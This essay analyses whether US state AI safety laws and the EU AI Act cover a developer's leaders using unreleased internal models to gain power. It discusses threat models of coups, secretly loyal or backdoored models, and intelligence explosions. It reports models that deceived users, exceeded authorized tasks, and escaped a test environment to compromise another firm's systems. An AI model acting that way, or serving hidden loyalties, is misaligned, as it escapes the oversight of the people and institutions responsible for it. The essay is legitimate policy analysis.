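# Do AI safety statutes cover a developer's own use of unreleased models to gain power?

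## What leaders could do with unreleased models, and which laws apply

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each adopted a law that requires the largest of these developers to manage severe risks from their models. The familiar risks are that an outsider uses a released model to commit crimes, or that a model escapes its developer's control. But a developer's own leaders could also use an unreleased model, one that neither customers nor the public can access, to accumulate power. Leaders here are the executives, directors and controlling owners who can direct how the company uses its models. Power accumulation means gaining enough economic or political control, lawfully or unlawfully, to escape the usual checks. It is unsettled whether the four laws cover such conduct, and no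 court or regulator appears to have ruled on it.

### Internal use

Every model is at first available only to its developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines "internal deployment", or more plainly internal use, as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that internal use begins only when the system performs tasks and produces value for the company, so a half-built model does not count.

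Developers can keep a model in house for a long time before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public saw it, and kept Voice Engine, a speech model, for more than a year. Stix and colleagues expect companies to hold back more in future, for two reasons. Researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company, so a model that could do their work might be worth more to the company in internal use than in sales. Selling a model also lets competitors use it. Safe Superintelligence has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it won't release the models it trains before then. The prediction by Stix and colleagues rests on incentives, and the record since then is mixed. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after having it internally for a matter of weeks, by its own account.

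What staff use may differ a good deal from what customers get. Before release, a developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, filters the output and limits the tools that the model can reach. Inside, according to Kwon and Casper, frontier companies often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because an unrestricted model is more useful for research. The permissions can be wider too. Stix and colleagues sort them into three kinds:

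- access, such as reading the company's code or drawing on its computing power
- writing, such as producing the code that will train the next model
- execution, such as putting that code into service or operating other software and machines

An outside customer's chatbot cannot start a training run on the developer's servers. An internal research system might.

Employees with the right access can rewrite a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every user request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee could use it to make a model always act in that employee's own interest. They mention a somewhat similar public episode in which the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly for a time contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Access to an unreleased model might extend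 to the whole company, to chosen teams, to a few people at the top, or only to the chief executive, and when fewer people have access, fewer can see how the model is used. Stix and colleagues call their account of internal systems speculative because developers publish so little about them.

More has become public since Kwon and Casper wrote. They cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives a slightly lower and better-defined figure: its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May. OpenAI had aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That month, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had one by its own measurements, though people still set the research priorities. All of these claims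 come from the companies themselves.

In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, so staff were already working with it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, an announcement for business customers, describes engineers who used the model before launch to track down a memory fault, and marketing staff who edited video with it. Earlier models also "played a substantial role" in Astra's training, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Russian-language news item. Release did not give outsiders the same access as staff, since OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers at first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, has a section on internal deployment that takes up less than one of its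 more than seventy pages.

Some models are never released. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI had dropped an October launch because the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to OpenAI's high bar for models released to users. A decision about release doesn't establish whether OpenAI's staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra, so the model is not a proven case of continued internal use.

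A firmer example of a model kept for internal use comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release played the main part, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт. The report describes models overcoming their restrictions but no executive ordering them to, so it is weak evidence about leaders, though fairly good evidence that an unreleased model can get into other organisations' computers.

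### The feared route to power

Stix and colleagues describe two threat scenarios. In the first, humans lose control of an AI system that pursues its own goals. In the second, which doesn't require a loss of control, an individual, a small group or a whole company gains power through an internal "intelligence explosion", a self-reinforcing cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Stix and colleagues use a short calculation to illustrate the possible speed of progress. Suppose algorithms now improve threefold a year, so that after twelve months a developer needs a third of the computing power for the same result. If the company's best model raises this to ninefold a year, the time *t* needed for what used to be a year's progress satisfies 9^*t* = 3, so *t* = 0.5, or six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, although on an exponential scale the company moves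 twice as fast. The calculation illustrates the scale of the effect but assumes the boost, so it is not evidence that the boost will happen.

In this scenario, the company's power would then grow undetected, because progress from better software requires no new data centres for outsiders to notice. It would also grow unconstrained. The company could copy its AI workers at will and run them around the clock, and might outcompete human firms in almost any sector. Regulators work too slowly to keep up with such a company, and organised labour would have little leverage over a firm that hardly needs employees.

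Economic power could then become political power without anyone planning it, if governments came to depend on the company's models for strategic work. Stix and colleagues also describe a deliberate version, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. Their use of it may be harmless at first, but the purpose drifts until they are having the model write persuasive material, find and exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and plan complicated schemes. Corporate abuse ordinarily requires many people and leaves written records, but this kind might do neither. In the most extreme case, the group stages a coup by hacking automated military systems, developing weapons in secret or paralysing the state's response before anyone can organise resistance.

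*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, deals only with coups. It starts from the old observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove the need for these people. The report names three risk factors.

The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal only to an institution's leader. This could happen without bad intent at the start. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a company trains its AI systems that work as engineers to follow any legal instruction, and managers reject further ethical limits because they would reduce productivity. The systems will then carry out unethical but legal orders, possibly including an order to build loyalties into their successors.

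The second factor is secret loyalty. A chief executive could direct AI workers to make the next generation of models covertly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until loyal models reached the government or the army. Forethought points to laboratory demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. These demonstrations make the technique credible, but they don't show an executive using it.

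Third, a handful of people might have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system with human-level efficiency, so these people would have an advantage in numbers as well as skill.

Both works argue about the future, and neither reports a case of a developer's leaders seizing power in this way. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three factors depended on AI "much more advanced" than the systems of that time, and that the first two also required governments or militaries to adopt AI in key roles. AI has since moved closer to that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many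 well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Exclusive access to a cyber weapon is therefore possible today. Astra's abilities are much weaker evidence about whether an army would let a single company's software control its weapons, which the larger coup scenarios require.

### Three hypothetical cases

Smaller and earlier conduct is a better test of a safety statute than a coup, since anyone able to carry out a coup would have little to fear from a fine. The three cases below are hypothetical.

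In the *break-in case*, a chief executive directs an unreleased model to break into the computers of rival companies and public agencies. The model succeeds, and the victims estimate their loss at $1.5 billion. This is the easiest of the three cases to recognise as harm because it involves identifiable victims, an obvious intrusion and a financial loss.

In the *hidden-loyalty case*, an executive secretly has the company's models trained to serve him over the company, without the board's knowledge. He deceives his employer first, and there is no outside victim, at least at the start. Nothing has to go visibly wrong as long as he asks the models for nothing unusual.

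In the *slow-accumulation case*, the leaders use an unreleased model for months of trading, research and political persuasion. The model earns $4 billion in a year, part of which funds the persuasion. No single event causes the harm, and no identifiable person suffers an injury. Much of the conduct might be legal if each step were judged alone. This case comes closest to the economic half of the scenario Stix and colleagues describe, and it is the hardest to fit into a law about dangerous incidents.

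### The four laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions on internal use, as Kwon and Casper show section by section. It takes effect later, on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, also requires the largest developers to manage severe risks.

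The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks. It adds duties for the most capable of these models, those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to that class.

| Law | Who is bound | What starts the duties | Who enforces | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on large ones | Reaching the size thresholds, for a published risk framework and reports to the state; offering a model to a third party, for a public transparency report | California's Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
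| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, plus registration before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | New York's Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services keeps the register | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with added duties where there is systemic risk | Placing the model on the Union market; whether internal use can count is disputed | European Commission | August 2, 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers a year later |

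Each of the three laws in the table uses release to someone outside the company as a trigger, though both state laws also have clauses on internal use. Kwon and Casper trace this to product regulation. A regulator of kettles can assume that the manufacturer finishes the design before selling it and that the danger begins when customers use it, so it makes sense to attach the duties to the sale. The sale also makes the product visible, because buyers complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for faults. None of this happens with an internal model. Its developer may also retrain it and connect it to new tools from week to week, without ever reaching a launch date that would require a check.

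The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, even if they had released nothing. But the bill bans non-compliant developers only from deploying their models, and it defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its strongest model in house could therefore ignore the requests without coming under the ban.

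Product law also treats the manufacturer as the party that guards against misuse by others. In the break-in case, the person misusing the model runs the manufacturer. He can order the safeguards turned off, and the employees who would normally report a dangerous user work for him.

Oversight before sale has plenty of precedent. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins. A firm that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that it presents no unreasonable risk to health or the environment. But these rules were designed to address accidents, side effects and exposure from products such as reactors and pesticides, which do not particularly help their owners gain political power.

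## The view that existing duties already reach internal use by leaders

California's SB 53 can apply to a model that its developer has not released. The argument that state laws already cover leaders who misuse such a model starts from this fact and relies on a handful of clauses, which New York and Illinois largely copied. Kwon and Casper found SB 53 and the RAISE Act the most explicit about internal use among the American and European rules they compared. Their finding concerns internal use in general. Whether the clauses cover a chief executive or a controlling owner has to be inferred from the wording, and the inference is stronger for some clauses than for others.

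### Bound from the start of training

*California SB 53* (2025), in the online AI law archive AGORA, reproduces the act as passed. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which may be months before it has a product to sell. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A half-trained model may therefore fall outside duties that concern frontier models, even though the act already binds its developer.

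That gap matters little for the three hypothetical cases, which all involve working models. Retraining a model doesn't remove it from the act's coverage either, because the count of operations includes fine-tuning and other material changes as well as the original run. So in the hidden-loyalty case, the version the executive secretly altered is still a frontier model.

The revenue threshold is more of a problem for this view. Most of the relevant duties bind only large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares an owner with it, so an owner with a large company could not escape the duties by having a small subsidiary train the model. But Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing before it has a superintelligence,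 could train a frontier model and owe the state no risk framework if it and its affiliates had too little revenue. In the slow-accumulation case, the $4 billion from trading would presumably count as revenue, but only from the following January.

SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to certain very large harms. The case for coverage rests on the four listed activities, especially "use", while the opposing view rests mainly on the limits on which harms count.

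The act defines "deploy" separately, as making a model available to a third party. If "use" meant use by customers, it would add almost nothing to "deployment", and courts generally avoid readings that make a word redundant. Grammatically, the use is also the developer's own. A company acts through its officers, so a chief executive who orders a model to break into a rival's computers for the company's benefit is a fairly ordinary example of a developer using its model. The case is harder if an executive works secretly against the company, because the company could argue that the use was the executive's alone.

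### The clauses on internal conduct

Every large frontier developer, whether or not it releases anything, must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Four of the ten topics the framework must cover relate to what happens inside the company.

Section 22757.12(a)(4) requires the developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The months of use in the slow-accumulation case would very likely count as extensive, so a review should have come first.

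The clause on model weights, (a)(7), fits the hidden-loyalty case best. Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so retraining a model to serve someone else changes its weights. The framework must cover security practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The executive is an internal party, and the board has approved nothing. The clause also doesn't mention catastrophic risk, although the act defines the whole framework as a set of protocols for managing that risk. It is unclear whether the change would be "unauthorized" if the company's rules allow its chief executive to approve any training run, because he may have authorized it himself.

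Under (a)(9), the framework must also describe governance practices that "ensure implementation" of the other processes. On a demanding reading, a safeguard that one person can switch off doesn't ensure implementation, so the company needs a check that binds its own leaders, such as a board vote or a second person's approval. But the clause doesn't specify a check, and a company could argue that a compliance department that answers to the chief executive is enough.

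The broadest clause is (a)(10), which covers "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". It does not require the use to be extensive and makes no exception for high-ranking users, so it covers a chief executive's use of an unreleased model if it covers a junior engineer's.

Other parts of SB 53 also support this view. A report of a critical safety incident, such as a catastrophic harm that has actually occurred, must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). These requirements would be odd in a law that concerned only released products.

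### The meaning of "including"

After referring to internal use, clause (a)(10) adds "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms." This phrase describes a model that misbehaves, but in the break-in case the model does exactly what its user wants. The argument for coverage therefore depends on reading the phrase as one example of a risk from internal use, with misuse by people as another.

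In ordinary English, the words after "including" name part of a larger class. A landlord who bans pets, including cats, has also banned dogs. SB 53 uses the word the same way elsewhere. It refers to "theft, including theft by false pretense", and it requires developers to report urgent dangers to an appropriate authority, "including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency". Where the drafters wanted a closed list, they used different wording, as in the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a model to be "doing any of the following".

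SB 53 also contains the longer phrase "including, but not limited to", so an opponent could argue that the drafters would have used it here if they had wanted an open list. This argument is weak in California because the long phrase appears in provisions on a public computing cluster, which belong to a different legal code, and because the short version plainly introduces examples elsewhere.

A better objection is that the list, though open, may cover only technical failures. Examples affect how people understand the general words before them. Someone who reads about internal risks, "including" a model that evades oversight, may well take the subject to be technical failure. A court could then extend the list to other technical failures but not to a model that works perfectly for a malicious boss. The word "including" alone doesn't rule out that reading.

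The act's statement of purpose helps to answer it. The legislature found that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave AI-enabled hacking as an example. Section 5(b) adds that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which means resolving doubtful wording in favour of those purposes. One of them is evidently to address malicious use, and the finding does not exempt malicious users who run the developer. On this basis, the break-in case fits (a)(10) rather well.

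Liberal construction can help a court choose between two meanings the words can support, but it cannot create a duty the legislature left out. Some of the findings also favour a narrower reading. One describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", and another calls for due care in "development and deployment" without mentioning use. No finding mentions the concentration of power in a developer's leadership.

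The hidden-loyalty case may not depend on any of this. If the executive has trained a model to serve him and to hide that loyalty from the company's monitoring, the model itself is circumventing oversight mechanisms. Its behaviour then falls under the example in (a)(10), even though a person caused it. It is unclear, however, whether "oversight" still means the company's oversight when the person evading it directs the company.

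### The New York and Illinois versions

The RAISE Act's current wording comes from an amendment that New York's governor negotiated with lawmakers and signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced much of the text with California's wording but kept several New York provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

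Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using the same core template. Their provisions on internal use match very closely, as the table shows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
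|---|---|---|---|
| Review before extensive internal use | § 22757.12(a)(4) | § 1421(1)(d) | § 10(a)(4) |
| Security of unreleased weights against insiders | § 22757.12(a)(7) | § 1421(1)(g) | § 10(a)(7) |
| Internal governance | § 22757.12(a)(9) | § 1421(1)(i) | § 10(a)(9) |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | § 22757.12(a)(10) | § 1421(1)(j) | § 10(a)(10) |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
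| Liberal-construction clause | Yes | No | No |
| Framework duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The amended New York text, bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), sets stricter requirements for the framework's content than California's law does. A company might comply with California's law by stating that senior staff's use of internal models receives appropriate review. That statement would not be enough in New York, where the company would have to explain in detail how it handles such use.

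New York's law gives less support than California's for reading "including" broadly. The legislature copied many of California's findings but left out the words about malicious uses and malfunctions, and it enacted no instruction to construe the law liberally. The longer phrase "including but not limited to" also appears in the same article as the internal-use clause, so an opponent has a stronger argument than in California that "including" alone is narrower. Illinois's SB 315 has the same weakness because it uses the longer phrase in its section on frameworks and audits. An argument that works for SB 53 could therefore fail for the other two laws, despite the shared clauses.

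RAISE applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". The words "developed" and "operating" would be pointless if the law covered only models available in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which would seem to exclude a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Wiley alert keeps the statutory phrase. If engineers in a Manhattan office are training an unreleased model, the law very probably covers it, but it might not cover a company that develops and runs its model entirely in California.

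New York's registration requirement also makes a privately held company list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. State officials will therefore know the names of many of the people whose power is at issue, but the filing doesn't cover how those people use the company's models. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes a similar requirement starting in 2027. Starting in 2028, it also requires a yearly outside audit, which must assess the developer's internal controls.

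The New York office that keeps the register can also adopt rules to implement the article. It could perhaps use them to clarify that the internal-use clause covers misuse by a developer's own staff, which would settle the question without another bill.

### Earlier bills and what survived of them

California and New York both considered stronger rules on a developer's own use. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to assess whether a covered model could cause or enable critical harm before they used it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. It would have prohibited that use if the risk was unreasonable. The first text of New York's RAISE Act prohibited any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined "deploy" to include using a model.

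The later laws narrowed "deploy" to mean release to third parties and dropped the prohibition, but they kept "use" in the definition of the risk and included separate clauses on internal use. Supporters of the broad view can fairly claim continuity, since lawmakers had a developer's own conduct in mind from the beginning and never removed it from the subject matter. But the same history weakens the argument that the current text contains a ban, because the legislatures considered a ban and instead enacted a duty to write and follow a framework.

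The final version of RAISE also changed who counts as a large developer. Under the first text, a company qualified if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains. The final version replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The change makes little difference to most developers, since they both spend and earn a great deal. But for a company that spends heavily on training and sells nothing, it determines whether the framework duty applies at all, and such a company is also the most likely to keep a powerful model entirely to itself.

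### How far other laws define "deploy"

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU to see whether their language could cover internal use. They found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

Some texts clearly cover internal use. Three bills in the US Senate and one in Vermont define a deployer as someone who uses or operates an AI system, with wording such as "for internal use" or "for the entity itself". A company that builds a system and runs it in house would then have the duties of both developer and deployer. Other texts cover internal use through broad definitions. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defines "deploy" as to "use" a high-risk system. Because the definition doesn't require the use to be external, Stix and colleagues consider it reasonable to include use within the company. A Texas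 bill defined the word as to "put into effect or commercialize", and they argue that the "or" implies a system can be in effect without being on sale. They read the EU AI Act's phrase "putting into service" in a similar way, though that reading has its own difficulties.

For the three state safety laws, this review is indirect support at best. Stix and colleagues wrote before SB 53 passed, and their list of supporting texts includes neither SB 1047 nor RAISE. More importantly, SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 all define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the word cannot have the broad meaning there that the review found in other texts. The review still supports the more modest point that American legislators have repeatedly treated a company's use of its own AI as a proper subject for regulation. In the state safety laws, they did so through the word "use" and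 the clauses on internal use.

A law can also cover internal use without imposing a relevant duty. Stix and colleagues give the example of a developer that uses a new system to allocate tasks among its research engineers. On their reading of a Washington State bill, the developer could be a deployer and have to avoid discrimination in how the system assigns the work. That duty would not stop the company's chief executive from using the system to break into a government agency.

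Stix and colleagues describe what the language could in theory support, and state that they do not recommend reading existing laws to include internal deployment. Their review shows that the broad reading is possible, but a lawyer could not cite it as an endorsement.

### Vague thresholds and self-written rules

None of the three states defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that California's and New York's laws leave open whether the term depends on how long or how much the company uses a model, how far it has integrated the model into its work, or how heavily it relies on the results. The review clause also presupposes that the company decides to begin extensive use, but it may never make that decision. Use may instead grow gradually, as researchers try a model on a few tasks, colleagues borrow it, and the company comes to depend on it after some months.

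This objection weakens the review clause more than the argument as a whole. The break-in might take only a weekend, which would hardly count as extensive use, but (a)(10) applies to risk from internal use of any length, and the clauses on weights and governance don't contain the word "extensively" either. The leaders in the slow-accumulation case could benefit from the vagueness during the first weeks, but after months of trading and persuasion their use would be extensive by any ordinary definition.

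The more serious problem is that most of these clauses require the developer to describe its approach to a topic without setting a level of safety that the approach must reach. A company could comply on paper with a thin account of how it supervises its leaders, or with an account of internal risk that covers rogue models but not misuse by executives.

Supporters of the broad view have a partial answer. SB 53 requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own rules. Suppose a framework requires two senior engineers to approve every change to unreleased weights, and the executive in the hidden-loyalty case makes the change alone. The company has then failed to comply with its framework, and the state could act before the altered model injures anyone. If the company had meanwhile told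 the public it was following the framework, that statement could be a separate violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

If the framework instead allows the chief executive to approve such changes alone, the same conduct no longer violates it. The Attorney General could still argue that the framework fails to cover governance properly, but the statute sets no standard for proper governance. Leaders who dislike a rule can also amend the framework, as long as the company publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The leaders' legal duties therefore depend heavily on a document they control.

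The penalties are small too. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.025% of what the model earns in the slow-accumulation case. The company pays it, even in the hidden-loyalty case, where the executive deceived the company. New York's law expressly lets a developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm, so if the board discovered the scheme, the company's lawyers could blame the executive when the state sought the penalty.

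## The view that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out

SB 53's clauses on internal use require a developer to manage only "catastrophic risk". If a leader's scheme falls outside the act's definition of that term, the developer has no duty under these clauses to assess it, guard against it or report it, however much damage it might do. The argument against coverage therefore depends mostly on this definition. It is strong for the slow-accumulation case. In the break-in case, it is stronger the more closely the chief executive watches the model.

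### One definition behind every duty

A frontier AI framework is by definition a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the definition of catastrophic risk limits all ten topics the framework must cover. The summaries that large developers send to Cal OES also concern catastrophic risk. Developers send them every three months by default, according to the text in AGORA.

Incident reporting is a partial exception. Besides harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a developer must report two kinds of incident that the definition doesn't limit, if they cause even one death or bodily injury. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft. The second is a loss of control over a model. These rules don't cover much power accumulation, since breaking into a rival's files or trading for a year injures nobody physically.

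### The four tests

A risk is catastrophic only if it passes all of these tests:

- It must be "foreseeable and material", and it must come from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- The harm at stake must be very large: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the damaged or lost property is worth over $1 billion.
- The harm must arise from "a single incident".
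- In that incident the model must do one of three things. It may give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Or it may evade the control of its developer or user, which matters mainly in the hidden-loyalty case.

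On the most natural reading of the text, the cases come out as follows.

| Test | Break-in, chief executive approves each step | Break-in, agents left alone | Slow accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Size of harm | Depends on whether copied secrets count | Depends on whether copied secrets count | Probably not met |
| Single incident | Probably | Probably | Not met |
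| Listed conduct | Not met | Met | Mostly not met |
| Catastrophic risk? | No | Possibly | No |

The legislature's own papers make it hard for a company to argue that the risk is unforeseeable on the ground that no reasonable board expects its chief executive to order a crime. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks warns that people who control powerful systems may use them to "suppress dissent, spread propaganda and disinformation, and otherwise advance ...".

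But the same passage also supports the view that the definition leaves this danger out. The committee's staff described the danger almost exactly, then explained a definition that has no category for it. A court could infer that the legislature knew of the problem and left it out. The inference isn't very strong, because the warning appears in a background section on AI risks in general, and few of those risks made it into the bill.

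### Copied secrets and fallen share prices

The victims of the break-in put their loss at $1.5 billion. Whether that meets the definition of catastrophic risk depends on what they lost, even though the total looks large enough. Suppose they spent $400 million repairing systems and restoring erased data, the secrets the model copied were worth $700 million, and the remaining $400 million was a fall in their share prices.

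The fall in share prices is excluded, because section 22757.16 provides that a loss in the value of equity (ownership stakes such as shares) does not count as damage to or loss of property. The remaining loss is $1.1 billion if the copied secrets count and $400 million if they don't, so the result depends on whether they count.

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", and a trade secret is naturally described as intangible property. The word "loss" is harder to apply, because after the break-in the rival still has its files and can go on using them. One can fairly argue that copying damages the secret without removing it, since the rival loses exclusivity, which is nearly all of a secret's value. But "loss" ordinarily means that the owner no longer has the thing. Under that reading, "intangible" would still cover stolen digital money and erased data.

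In one place, the Assembly committee describes the threshold as damage to "rights in money or property", apparently left over from an earlier draft. That wording would have helped the victims more than the enacted definition, which doesn't mention rights, because copying a secret clearly injures the owner's right to keep it. The state could argue that the change was only a matter of drafting, and the company could argue that it narrowed the test.

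Even if secrets count, the equity exclusion makes them hard to value. A young AI company may have few valuable assets apart from its training methods. If a competitor copies them, the company's value collapses, and its investors' loss largely overlaps with the loss of the secret. The state would have to price the secret separately, and the developer would insist that the whole loss was a loss of equity value.

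The number of victims causes a smaller problem. If the model broke into six organisations and each lost $250 million, no single victim's loss comes near the threshold. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so it is unclear whether the losses can be added together. The intrusions are probably a single incident, since one model carried them out on one order over one weekend, but the developer could argue that breaking into six networks was six incidents.

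### Months of trading and persuasion

The slow-accumulation case meets almost none of the definition's requirements. The $4 billion that the model earns is a gain to the company, and the definition covers only losses to others. Some of the people on the other side of the trades lost money, but losing money on a trade is not normally damage to property. The act also expressly excludes losses that consist of a fall in the price of their shares.

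This exclusion leaves out much of the visible effect of economic dominance. A company that uses its unreleased model to outcompete whole industries lowers the value of its rivals' businesses without physically damaging their property. Stix and colleagues describe a developer that could outcompete human firms in almost any sector. The losses in that scenario would be enormous, and a large part of them would be losses of equity.

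There is also no single incident. A supporter of coverage could call the months of trading and campaigning one long incident, but then the word "single" would exclude very little. The conduct doesn't fit the definition either. Trading and persuasion are not cyberattacks, and the only other crimes on the list are murder, assault, extortion and theft. The list omits bribery, insider trading and offences against election law. If the model tricked trading partners out of their money without supervision, that might be "theft by false pretense", which the act includes, and one such fraud worth more than $1 billion could qualify. The developer would then have to manage the risk of that fraud, but still not the risk that its leaders become too powerful.

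The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention persuasion, although the Assembly committee saw this danger too. In its analysis, the committee described people who form bonds with chatbots designed to flatter them, and worried that these people may become susceptible to "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors".

### How closely the chief executive watches

Whether the definition of catastrophic risk covers the break-in case depends on whether the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", as two versions of the case show.

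In one case, the chief executive approves every step. The model lists possible targets and he picks one. It finds a flaw in the target's software and writes code to exploit it, and he tells it to go ahead. It shows him the files it has reached and he chooses which to copy. This is human supervision in any ordinary sense, so the cyberattack falls outside the definition whether the victims lose $1.5 billion or $15 billion.

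In the other version, he types one instruction on a Friday evening, asking for his rivals' training methods and whatever the agencies hold on his company, and goes home. Several hundred agents, copies of the model that can act on their own, choose the targets, break in and copy the files. He reads the results on Monday. This fits the definition fairly well. The company could object that he set the goal and could have stopped the agents at any time. But if setting a goal counted as oversight, the clause would cover only models that nobody had given a goal. And being able to stop the agents is hardly "intervention" if he never tries to.

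The more closely he directs the crime, the less likely SB 53 is to cover it. In cases between the two versions, the wording favours him, because any meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision is enough to take the attack outside the definition. If he checked in on Saturday and told the agents to leave a hospital's network alone, the company could call that a meaningful intervention.

The condition reflects the legislature's focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to what earlier technology already allowed. The Assembly committee explains that the bill follows advice from a working group that Governor Newsom convened, which told lawmakers to concentrate on this risk. Models can act "with minimal or no human prompting", so they can commit crimes in ways that older tools could not. On this logic, a person who guides a model through breaking into someone's computers is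 committing an ordinary crime with a better tool. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules than SB 53's, reads the clause the same way, summarising it as "autonomous criminal activity".

But the committee also gives a reason that doesn't fit the condition. According to its analysis, a large-scale cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and find the weak points itself. That added danger is the same whether or not somebody approves each step. A chief executive who knows nothing about hacking can now direct an attack that he could not have carried out before, which is marginal risk by the working group's standard.

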